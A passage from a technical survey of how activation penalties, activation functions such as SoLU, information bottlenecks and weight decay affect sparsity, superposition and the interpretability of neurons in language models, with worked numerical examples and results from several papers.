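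The second remedy mixed random noise into the incoming weights of dead neurons after every step, replacing 10% of the old value each time. It also revived nearly all dead neurons, while the average number of active neurons stayed at 29. Accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 46.6%, against 46.2% without the remedy and 46.4% for a model with no penalty. These differences are too small to show that reviving the neurons improved the model, though it evidently did no harm.

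Sparse autoencoders allow a more targeted approach, because their reconstruction error shows what is missing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues add a second loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones left out, which gives the dead features a gradient again. They also start each feature with matching incoming and outgoing weights, so that it initially writes in the direction it detects. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature autoencoder were dead. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an alternative, a small penalty on the inputs of dead features that pushes those inputs back up towards the threshold.

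When the weights are sparse, a neuron can also die by losing its connections. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights on each neuron of their weight-sparse transformers. They came to doubt this rule, which made the loss slightly worse and did not clearly improve interpretability. It may also keep alive neurons the model has no use for, which could make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic than the rest of the model.

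## Penalties that shrink hidden states or limit what they carry

### Activation regularisation in recurrent networks

In 2017 most leading language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a vector called the hidden state from each word to the next. On small datasets they overfitted, learning details of the training text that did not help them predict new text. Merity, McCann and Socher (2017), in *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, tried to reduce this overfitting by penalising the hidden state. They were not trying to make the networks more interpretable.

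They used two penalties. Activation regularisation adds the length of the hidden state to the loss at every step t:

α‖m ⊙ hₜ‖₂

Here hₜ is the output of the network's last layer and α sets the strength of the penalty. The mask m comes from dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training. Multiplying by m restricts the penalty to the entries that dropout kept, which worked better than penalising all of them.

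Temporal activation regularisation penalises the change from one step to the next, with strength β:

β‖hₜ − hₜ₊₁‖₂

If the hidden state moves from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5), the activation penalty on the first state is 0.5α and the temporal penalty is 0.1β. Like the squared L2 penalty, activation regularisation shrinks all entries in the same proportion, so it favours hidden states that are weak in magnitude but not sparse. The temporal penalty doesn't limit size, since it is zero for any state that never changes, however large.

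Most of the experiments used a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a long-term memory cₜ alongside hₜ. Merity and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 70 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a small dataset, activation regularisation alone lowered validation perplexity from 78.4 to 73.0 at α = 7, and temporal regularisation alone lowered it to 74.1 at β = 7. Raising either coefficient to 9 made the results slightly worse. The table shows perplexity on the test set with and without both penalties.

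| Network | Dataset | Parameters | No penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 650 units | Penn Treebank | 13M | 74.8 | 68.9 |
| LSTM, 950 units | Penn Treebank | 24M | 72.2 | 66.9 |
| LSTM, 1,500 units | Penn Treebank | 51M | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| LSTM, 650 units | WikiText-2 | 28M | 84.9 | 81.8 |
| GRU, 650 units | Penn Treebank | 13M | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Simple recurrent network, 650 units | Penn Treebank | 13M | 667.5 | 227.8 |

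With the penalties, the smallest LSTM nearly matched an unpenalized one with four times as many parameters. The benefit fell from 5.9 points to 2.9 as the LSTM grew. For the last three rows, Merity and colleagues reused the coefficients they had tuned for the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, so better coefficients may exist.

Lower perplexity doesn't show that the hidden states carried less information. The penalties don't apply to the LSTM's long-term memory, so information can stay there while hₜ is small. The network can also use the rescaling loophole, shrinking hₜ and enlarging the output matrix to compensate. Weight decay, at 10⁻⁷, was too weak to do much to prevent this. One obstacle to rescaling was that the output matrix also served as the table of input word vectors, so enlarging it changed the network's inputs too.

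### Why transformers are different

In the LSTM, the size of hₜ directly affects the prediction. Halving hₜ halves every word's score, apart from a bias term, which makes the predicted probabilities more even. A transformer's normalisation layers remove this effect, so a penalty can shrink the whole residual stream without changing the predictions.

The penalty would still affect training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the gradient passing back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the root mean square (rms) of the vector's entries. If the stream is ten times smaller, the gradient reaching it is ten times larger. They tested this by deleting large entries one at a time. The product of gradient length and rms stayed roughly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, as the formula predicts.

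Large entries can also be useful. Transformers typically develop a few entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and a normalisation layer shrinks the other entries when one is very large. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it turns (1, 1, 1, 10) into roughly (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2). Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models use large entries to rescale the others. When they capped the residual stream's entries at 1,000 while training a model with 2 billion parameters, the final loss rose by 0.006. With a cap of 100, training diverged. In a version with learned gates in its attention layers, which gave the model another way to rescale, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

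A penalty can remove large entries more gently than a cap. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds the average of (|A|/3)⁴ to the loss, where A is an entry of a transformer block's output. An entry of 1.5 contributes 0.06 to the sum being averaged, an entry of 3 contributes 1 and an entry of 30 contributes 10,000, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the largest values. In a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 32,889 to 19 and improved perplexity from 13.84 to 12.39. It was designed to allow training with 8-bit numbers, which large values overflow. With 8-bit training, the same model reached a perplexity of 12.58 with the penalty and 93.28 without it.

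These results seem to conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, since one group found that limiting large values hurts and the other found that it helps. A possible reason is that a capped entry has no gradient, whereas a penalised entry has one that pushes it down, which may let the model learn another way to rescale. The two groups also used different architectures and training settings, so the cause is uncertain.

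Another option is to pull vectors towards a standard length instead of towards zero. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, use the penalty

(‖h‖₂ − √d)² / d

where d is the number of entries. It is zero when the root mean square is 1. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. A feed-forward network began to solve new examples after 2,460 passes through the data with this penalty, 15,000 with a penalty that pulled activations towards zero, and 15,540 with strong weight decay alone. The target length therefore mattered much more than shrinkage did.

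In a transformer, the penalty was applied to the output of each attention layer and MLP before it joined the residual stream. The improvement over strong weight decay was smaller there, from 8,000 passes to 5,200. A small GPT-style model learning three-digit addition also improved less than the feed-forward network did. The paper suggests that the normalisation layers already had part of the penalty's effect.

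### When small means uninformative

A small activation can carry as much information as a large one, but only in the absence of noise. Suppose an entry has variance S across texts and the model adds random noise with variance N. If the noise is normally distributed, the result can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

about the original entry. At S/N = 3 the limit is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and at S/N = 0.1 it is about 0.07 bits. Halving the entry's size at S/N = 3 divides S by four, which lowers the limit from 1 bit to 0.40. In the earlier example (10a, 0.1b), noise of variance 1 limits the second entry to about 0.007 bits, down from a full bit.

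The noise has to be added before any step that could restore the signal's size. If a normalisation layer sits between the penalised vector and the noise, the model can shrink the vector without weakening the signal relative to the noise, because normalisation enlarges it again first.

Limiting information in this way doesn't encourage sparsity and may discourage it. Suppose a squared L2 penalty holds the total S/N across entries to 3. If one entry has all of it, that entry can carry at most 1 bit. If four entries share it equally, each has an S/N of 0.75 and can carry at most 0.40 bits, for a total of 1.6 bits. The model can therefore carry more information for the same penalty by using many weak entries.

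### The information bottleneck

A training objective can also limit information directly. The information bottleneck aims to keep only what a representation Z needs in order to predict an output Y, and to discard everything else about the input X. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, give the quantity to minimise as

I(X; Z) − βI(Y; Z)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A larger β keeps more information, and as β approaches zero, every input gets the same representation.

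It is usually impossible to calculate these terms for a neural network, because they depend on the distribution of Z over all possible inputs. The variational information bottleneck replaces that distribution with a simple one, r(z). *CyIN* (2026) uses a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The training loss becomes

task loss + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z))

In this version β multiplies the cost of carrying information, so a larger β keeps less. For each entry of z, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the entry's value at random from that normal distribution, which is q. The KL divergence measures how far q is from r. For one entry it is

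½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every text, z is pure noise.

The average KL is an upper bound on the information that z carries. *Cola2* (2026) shows that the average KL equals that information plus the divergence between r and the overall distribution of z, which can't be negative. The bound is exact if the means are normally distributed across texts with average 0 and variance S, and the noise has variance N = 1 − S. The average KL is then ½ ln(1 + S/N), the noisy-channel formula in nats. With S = 0.75 and N = 0.25, it equals 1 bit.

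The network also can't avoid this penalty by scaling down its hidden states. An entry with μ = σ = 1 has a penalty of 0.5 nats. If the network shrinks both to 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, but the penalty rises to 1.81 nats.

Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, tested a related objective on small transformers trained on stories. The models used noisy units in place of feed-forward neurons and were trained with a KL term added to the next-token loss. The KL term's reference distribution was learned and predicted each unit's value from its recent ones, so the term mainly penalised departures from that prediction. A further term kept the units' activity near a target level.

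In a comparison on 2,000 examples, the noisy model had a perplexity of 198 and a next-token accuracy of 17.5%, compared with 255 and 15.3% for an ordinary transformer. The average KL in its three layers was 0.21, 0.06 and 0.03. Since the noisy model also had the activity target and a short memory, we can't attribute its advantage to the KL term alone. With so few examples, the noise may also have reduced overfitting, much as the penalties on the LSTM did.

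In two runs on about 19,900 examples, the models used their information budgets unevenly across layers. One had a perplexity of 114.1 and KL values of 0.16, 0.19 and 0.00002 in its three layers. The other had a slightly better perplexity of 112.4, although the noisy units in both its second and third layers had KL values of about 0.00002 or less. Those units carried almost no information beyond what the learned reference already predicted. They hardly affected predictions, because the final step gave the first layer about 92% of the weight in both runs.

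An experiment in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested causal effect more directly. A text variational autoencoder compresses a sentence into one noisy vector, then predicts each word from that vector and the preceding words. Under a strong KL penalty, the vector carried little information, and swapping in the vector from another sentence barely changed the predicted probabilities. Allowing each dimension a small amount of KL without added penalty made the vector carry more information, and swapping then had a larger effect.

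The model could ignore the vector because it could also get information from the preceding words. Similarly, in a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP and attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens. A bottleneck on one component may therefore move information elsewhere without reducing the total.

### What a model keeps without a penalty

Ordinary training may already discard some information. Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2 7B, an open language model, through pretraining. Its representations first gained information about the input, then slowly lost some of it, moving towards the minimum needed to carry the same amount of information about the following text. In models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, representations showed little compression later in training. The measurements cover the identity of single tokens or short runs of tokens, and they use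 only the direction of each vector, so they give no evidence about its magnitude.

A model can approach this limit and still keep information it could discard. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that representations may keep information irrelevant to the prediction, and that residual connections tend to inhibit compression. Whether information is irrelevant also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. A fact about the current sentence may help predict a token twenty positions later even if it doesn't help predict the next one.

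Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how such features arise. They divided the training gradient, from the point of view of one token's representation at one layer, into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the prediction of the very next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which use this representation through attention.
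- The shared part comes from every path that bypasses this representation. It still matters because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful elsewhere can appear here too.

One of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks shows why pre-caching matters. The model reads a series of random tokens, then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". Knowing that the preceding token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next token in the series, which is random, but a later attention layer needs that information. When the researchers blocked the gradient from later predictions, their two-layer transformers couldn't learn the task.

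They then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that did not affect the next legal moves, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The pre-cached part contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and the shared part between 2.9 and 9.9. The pre-cached and shared parts therefore both helped create features that the next prediction did not need.

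Blocking the gradient from later predictions also hurt language modeling. In small transformers trained on children's stories, it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly doubles perplexity. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well in models trained with and without the blocked gradient, so removing pre-caching mostly harmed something other than simple syntax. A token's position in the full story showed the clearest sign of pre-caching, although each model received only a 64-token excerpt.

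Rofin and colleagues also looked for pre-cached features in Gemma 2 2B, a larger pretrained model. They deleted one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the prediction of the next token. Features with an unusually high or low ratio were more often related to code and formal structure than other features were.

These results matter for an information penalty because it applies to every feature at every token, whether or not the feature helps there. Because the total loss includes later predictions, a pre-cached feature can survive if it improves them by more than the penalty it adds. A feature that is present only because of shared weights has no benefit at that token, so it should be among the first removed. An information bottleneck whose only target is the next token would be riskier, because it would penalize pre-cached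 features even when they help later predictions. Blocking the gradient to these features hurts performance, which suggests that removing them could do serious damage.

### Hidden-state norm and reasoning

A penalty on magnitude could also remove something useful. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the L2 norm, or length, of the residual stream tends to be larger when a model is reasoning. They compared responses that included written-out reasoning to direct answers to the same questions, and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that differed most. Across the layers of three Qwen3 models and a Llama 3 model, the rank correlation between the stream's norm and the activation of these features was 0.84 to 0.88. Both rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers.

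Their explanation assumes that reasoning adds a vector nearly at right angles to what the residual stream already contains. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to one of length 10 gives a length of 11.2. However, part of the correlation may not be specific to reasoning, because the residual stream often grows with depth as layers add to it, and larger vectors tend to produce larger autoencoder activations. Comparing responses within a single layer avoids this problem. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher in responses with written-out reasoning.

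Zhang and colleagues also shrank residual stream vectors with unusually large norms, multiplying them by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. This severely reduced Qwen3-14B's performance on reasoning benchmarks. Shrinking an equal number of randomly chosen vectors in the same way did much less harm.

The test shows that the long vectors matter, but it doesn't show that their length is the reason. Normalisation cancels the shrinkage, so the next layer still reads nearly the same input. But the intervention changes the balance between old and new content. If a vector has length 100 and the next layer adds one of length 10, the old content outweighs the new by ten to one. After the intervention, the two are equal. The damage could therefore come from losing accumulated information. Zhang and colleagues say that the norm is not a complete measure of reasoning, since it also varies with the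 difficulty and subject of the task.

A squared L2 penalty pushes hardest on the longest vectors, so in these models it would fall most heavily on the tokens and layers where the signs of reasoning are strongest. If training shrank the whole stream equally, the differences between tokens would survive. If it shortened only the longest vectors, or pulled every vector towards the same length, it could weaken the existing content at those tokens relative to what later layers add. A model trained under the penalty from the start might adapt by making its later additions smaller too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this because they changed the norm only after training.

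## Softmax linear units and the features they hid

Researchers can change the activation function so that ordinary training produces sparser activations, without adding a penalty to the loss. By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had worked out how small transformers without MLPs operate, but they had made little progress on MLPs, where many neurons responded to several unrelated things. They suspected superposition was the cause. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to discourage superposition with a new activation function called SoLU.

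### How SoLU works

Many transformers at the time used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). GeLU acts on each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The share of neuron i is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons in the layer. A large input to one neuron therefore reduces every other neuron's share.

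The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. In the first vector, the first neuron's softmax share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3) = 0.95, so SoLU outputs (3.79, 0, 0, 0). In the second, each neuron's share is a quarter, so SoLU outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. GeLU would leave both vectors at a length of about 4. With SoLU, a feature that uses one neuron keeps nearly all of its size, while a feature that uses four equally loses three quarters of it.

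SoLU also favours strong activations over weak ones. It turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into about (0.48, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), so making the input four times larger makes the output about eight times larger. It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.90, 0.02, 1.90, 0.02). The participation ratio falls from 2.25 to 2.00, but L0 is still 4 because SoLU shrinks the weak entries without setting them to zero.

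### The cost in performance

SoLU on its own made neurons seem much more interpretable but hurt performance badly. Models that used it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts a drop like this. If a layer lowers its loss by representing more features than it has neurons, then discouraging superposition should raise the loss.

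"Softmax Linear Units" then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU to try to fix problems with the scale of the activations. This removed SoLU's performance penalty. The paper compared ordinary models with SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm, training both with the same settings at sizes from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model's loss matched that of an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. At 50 billion parameters, it matched an ordinary model 1% larger. On standard benchmarks, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent trend overall. They trained less than 1% slower than ordinary models.

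### Rating the neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the neurons had become easier to understand by rating 60 random neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

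In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35% without softmax linear units to about 60% with them. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons to 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank, but they suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

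They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. That model scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra LayerNorm alone.

Before SoLU, researchers could not interpret the first MLP layer. With it, they found that neurons there and in other early layers often combined tokens back into words. One responded to "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Neurons in the middle layers represented more abstract concepts. For example, one responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Neurons near the output often split words back into tokens. One was active on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, which helps the model write "stragglers".

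In a one-layer model, each neuron affects the output scores directly, so researchers could check their interpretation of a neuron against its effect. One neuron was active on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. It made tokens found in random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. Checking a neuron's effect gives better evidence than the ratings, which were based only on what activated a neuron.

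The ratings had another weakness, which Elhage and colleagues came to see as serious. They were based on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, so they showed only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that this is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, particularly once a design aims to make the strong activations monosemantic. SoLU is such a design, so the ratings covered only the activations most likely to have improved.

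### Features in small activations

The extra LayerNorm makes the small activations important. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive number beforehand changes nothing. The denominator of the softmax is one positive number shared by every neuron in the layer. LayerNorm therefore cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

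This is a case of the rescaling loophole described earlier. Dividing by the sum makes a vector small when its activity is spread over many neurons, but with the LayerNorm in place, this division doesn't affect the model's output. The exponential still affects the output by making large entries dominate. For example, inputs of 4 and 1 become 218 and 2.7.

Suppose a feature is spread equally across the first two of four neurons, and the fourth neuron responds strongly to something else. The table shows what happens to this feature with and without the fourth neuron.

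| | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neuron off | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Strong neuron on | (1, 1, 0, 5) | (0.02, 0.02, 0, 4.79) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.58, 1.73) |

When the strong neuron is off, the feature's activations are only 0.37 after SoLU, but LayerNorm scales them up so that the first two neurons differ from the third by 2. When the strong neuron is on, the difference is less than 0.01. The feature therefore has a large effect on later layers only when no neuron is strongly active.

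Elhage and colleagues proposed that their models had two tiers of features. Features in the first tier aligned with single neurons and dominated the layer whenever they were present. Features in the second were spread over many neurons and had a large effect only when first-tier features were absent. When rating neurons, Elhage and colleagues inspected the activations before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out features would appear only as faint activity.

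To look for the second tier, *Softmax Linear Units* compared passages at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. One seemingly interpretable neuron responded to "left" and "right", especially when the words described parts of the body. One author sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm, particularly among those that activated the neuron only slightly. This would be expected if the LayerNorm enlarged features that SoLU had shrunk. But the sorting was informal, the author knew which passages came from which side of the LayerNorm, and the count covered only one neuron.

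The recovery in performance is a second piece of evidence. SoLU alone hurt the models, and adding the LayerNorm, which can restore spread-out features, removed the damage. However, the LayerNorm may also have helped as the researchers first intended, by keeping activations at a convenient scale for training. Elhage and colleagues attribute at least part of the recovery to the hidden features. A more direct test would be to set the small activations to zero before the LayerNorm and measure how much the loss rises.

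If Elhage and colleagues are right, SoLU made the strong activations sparse and readable while other information moved into weak ones. The layer would then score as sparser on a measure such as the Hoyer index, even though the model's output still depended on the weak activations, which barely affect that score. Elhage and colleagues warned that this could give researchers a false sense of understanding every feature. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they could not understand before.

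The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to use superposition, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance by making its weights sparse. Another response is to set weak activations to exactly zero, since no later rescaling can recover them. Korznikov and colleagues did this with TopK because SoLU's soft sparsity does not guarantee that neurons are monosemantic.

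### Why one active neuron can have several meanings

Exact zeros don't guarantee monosemantic neurons either. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attempt at Anthropic to train models without superposition. The researchers went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition because features can't overlap across several neurons. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, but it explains the result with a small example.

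Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Its best strategy is to divide the probability equally among the tokens that are still possible given the neuron's state. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss and the squared error the same model would have if its target were 1 for the right token and 0 for the others.

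| Neuron is on for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty in a quarter of the texts, but three tokens remain possible in the rest. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens remain possible in every text. The second arrangement has the lower cross-entropy, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

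The reduction in loss from a neuron equals the information its state carries about the next token. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron that is on for a quarter of texts carries 0.56 nats, and one that is on for half carries 0.69, whether or not the texts that activate it have anything in common. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

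A neuron that responds to a single feature sometimes gives a lower loss than one shared between features. If A occurs in half of the texts and the other three features divide the rest equally, the loss is 0.55 when the neuron is on for A alone and 0.61 when it is on for A and B. But a feature such as Korean text occurs in far fewer than half of the texts in a typical English-language dataset, and a neuron's state is more informative when the neuron combines several features that rare.

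The example is conservative in one respect, because real neurons are not limited to on and off. A neuron could take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features. If the tokens are numbered from 0 to 3 and the model gives token i a score proportional to ih − i²/2, where h is the neuron's activation, the right token always has the highest score. With a large enough constant of proportionality, the loss is almost zero, even though a single neuron represents all four features.

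The argument assumes that there are more features than neurons. With four neurons, one of which is on at a time, the model can give each feature its own neuron and reach a loss of zero. Any sharing between on-off neurons would then make the loss worse. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so it is hard to say whether it has enough neurons. Very wide TopK layers, which a later section covers, have produced much more interpretable neurons than dense layers.

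The argument also depends on the loss. Under squared error, the last two rows of the table are tied, so training doesn't favour the shared neuron. If A is slightly more common than the others, at 30% of texts, giving the neuron to A alone has a lower squared error than sharing it (0.47 versus 0.50), but sharing still has the lower cross-entropy (0.69 versus 0.77).

Changing the loss can also determine whether features share neurons in a small trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Under squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all the features, and each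 neuron served 10 to 12 of them. The experiment didn't test cross-entropy.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models train on cross-entropy. They therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error instead. Their conclusion is stronger than their example supports, because the example leaves out layers with enough neurons for every feature.

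### Sharing by chance

Having enough neurons for every feature may not keep features from sharing them either. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a small autoencoder in which the random starting weights cause features to share neurons even though there are plenty for all of them.

The network has n features and m neurons, with m ≥ n. Each input contains a single feature with value 1, and the network has to reproduce it. Feature i has a code wᵢ, a vector whose entries are the neurons' activations when that feature is present. The network reads the features back by taking the inner product of the activations with each code and applying ReLU. Training minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty on the codes.

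Reconstruction is perfect if every code has length 1 and no two codes have a positive inner product. Two features can meet these conditions by using separate neurons, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). They can also share the first neuron with opposite signs, using the codes (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their inner product is then −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so neither feature appears in the output when only the other is present. Both arrangements have the same squared error and L1 penalty, so the training objective does not favor one over the other.

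The starting weights therefore decide between them. If we ignore constant factors and the interference between features, the size of an entry in wᵢ changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) · |entry| − λ

The first term comes from the squared error and is proportional to the entry's size, while the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount λ from every nonzero entry. If the code's squared length is 0.9 and λ is 0.02, an entry of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.01 and an entry of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. Large entries keep growing and small ones disappear until only one neuron is left, usually the one with the largest starting weight.

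Two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half of the time the signs are opposite, and the features can share the neuron permanently. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

n² / (4m)

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives an expected 64 shared neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, it still gives 4. Experimental results over this range closely matched the formula. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, so preventing sharing by adding neurons is much harder in this network than in the cross-entropy example.

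This result depends on the L1 penalty. Without it, rotating all the codes together would leave the loss unchanged, and asking which neuron represents a feature would have little meaning. The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, but different features can still share a neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can also lead to this sharing.

Two of the assumptions may not hold in a language model. The first is that features never occur together. If both features in the shared neuron were present, their activations of 1 and −1 would cancel, and the network would lose both. Training would therefore favor separating features that often occur together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The second assumption is that neurons can have negative activations, which ReLU neurons can't. Two features could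 still share a ReLU neuron if later layers could distinguish them from context, but the experiments did not test this.

When features share a neuron because sharing lowers the loss, separating them would make the model worse unless it also gained neurons. When they share one by accident, changing the course of training could be enough to separate them. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, and adding a little noise to their incoming weights. Further training might then give each copy one of the features.

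Observing that a neuron responds to unrelated things doesn't show which remedy it needs, and it is still unclear how much of this sharing in real networks is accidental.

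## Weight decay and how many features share a dimension

Weight decay limits the size of a model's weights and can also change how many features share a dimension. Liu and colleagues showed this in a small artificial network, where they knew every feature because they had generated the data. They adapted the network from the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues used to produce the pentagon described earlier.

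### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a hidden vector h = Wx with only m entries, where m is smaller than n. The network then reconstructs the list from h, using the same matrix in transposed form, a bias b and a ReLU:

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

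Training minimises the squared difference between the output and x, with more weight on errors in important features. Column i of W gives the direction of feature i. Its length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't.

Without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature, so a linear network never represents more than m features. The ReLU with a negative bias provides the kind of threshold that removed the pentagon's errors when only one feature was active.

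An example with two features and one dimension shows how rare features must be for sharing to lower the loss. Shi and colleagues work through a similar case. Suppose each feature independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store the first feature exactly and always output the average, p, for the second. Its expected squared error would be p(1 − p). It could instead store the two in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These outputs are correct unless both features are active, when h is zero and the network misses both. The expected error is then 2p².

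Sharing is better whenever p is below a third. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.09 without sharing and 0.02 with it, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.0099 and 0.0002. The benefit of representing the second feature is proportional to p, while the interference is proportional to p². *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same argument for networks of any width. If features are independent and rare, a network with m features at right angles can always lower its loss by adding another feature opposite an existing one.

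### Two settings of weight decay

In the original toy model, the rarity and importance of the features determined how much they overlapped. To vary the overlap without changing the data, Liu and colleagues added a weight decay term of strength γ to every training step. They gave all features equal importance but different frequencies. On average, one feature was active per input, and active features had values between 0 and 2.

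When γ is positive, each step shrinks every feature's vector by the same proportion. This leads to weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most frequent features, ideally without interference. When γ is negative, each step moves the length of every vector towards 1. This leads to strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features and they overlap. To tell the regimes apart, Liu and colleagues counted the vectors longer than one half and found about m in the weak regime and n in the strong one.

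A short calculation suggests why positive weight decay removes rare features. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and its vector has length s. If we ignore interference and the bias, the network outputs s²v when the correct value is v. Since v² averages 4/3, the expected squared error is (4/3)p(1 − s²)². If we treat weight decay as a penalty of ½δs², the total is lowest at

s² = 1 − 3δ/(16p)

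or at zero if this is negative. With δ = 0.01, a feature that is active in 1% of inputs keeps a length of 0.90, while one that is active in 0.1% disappears.

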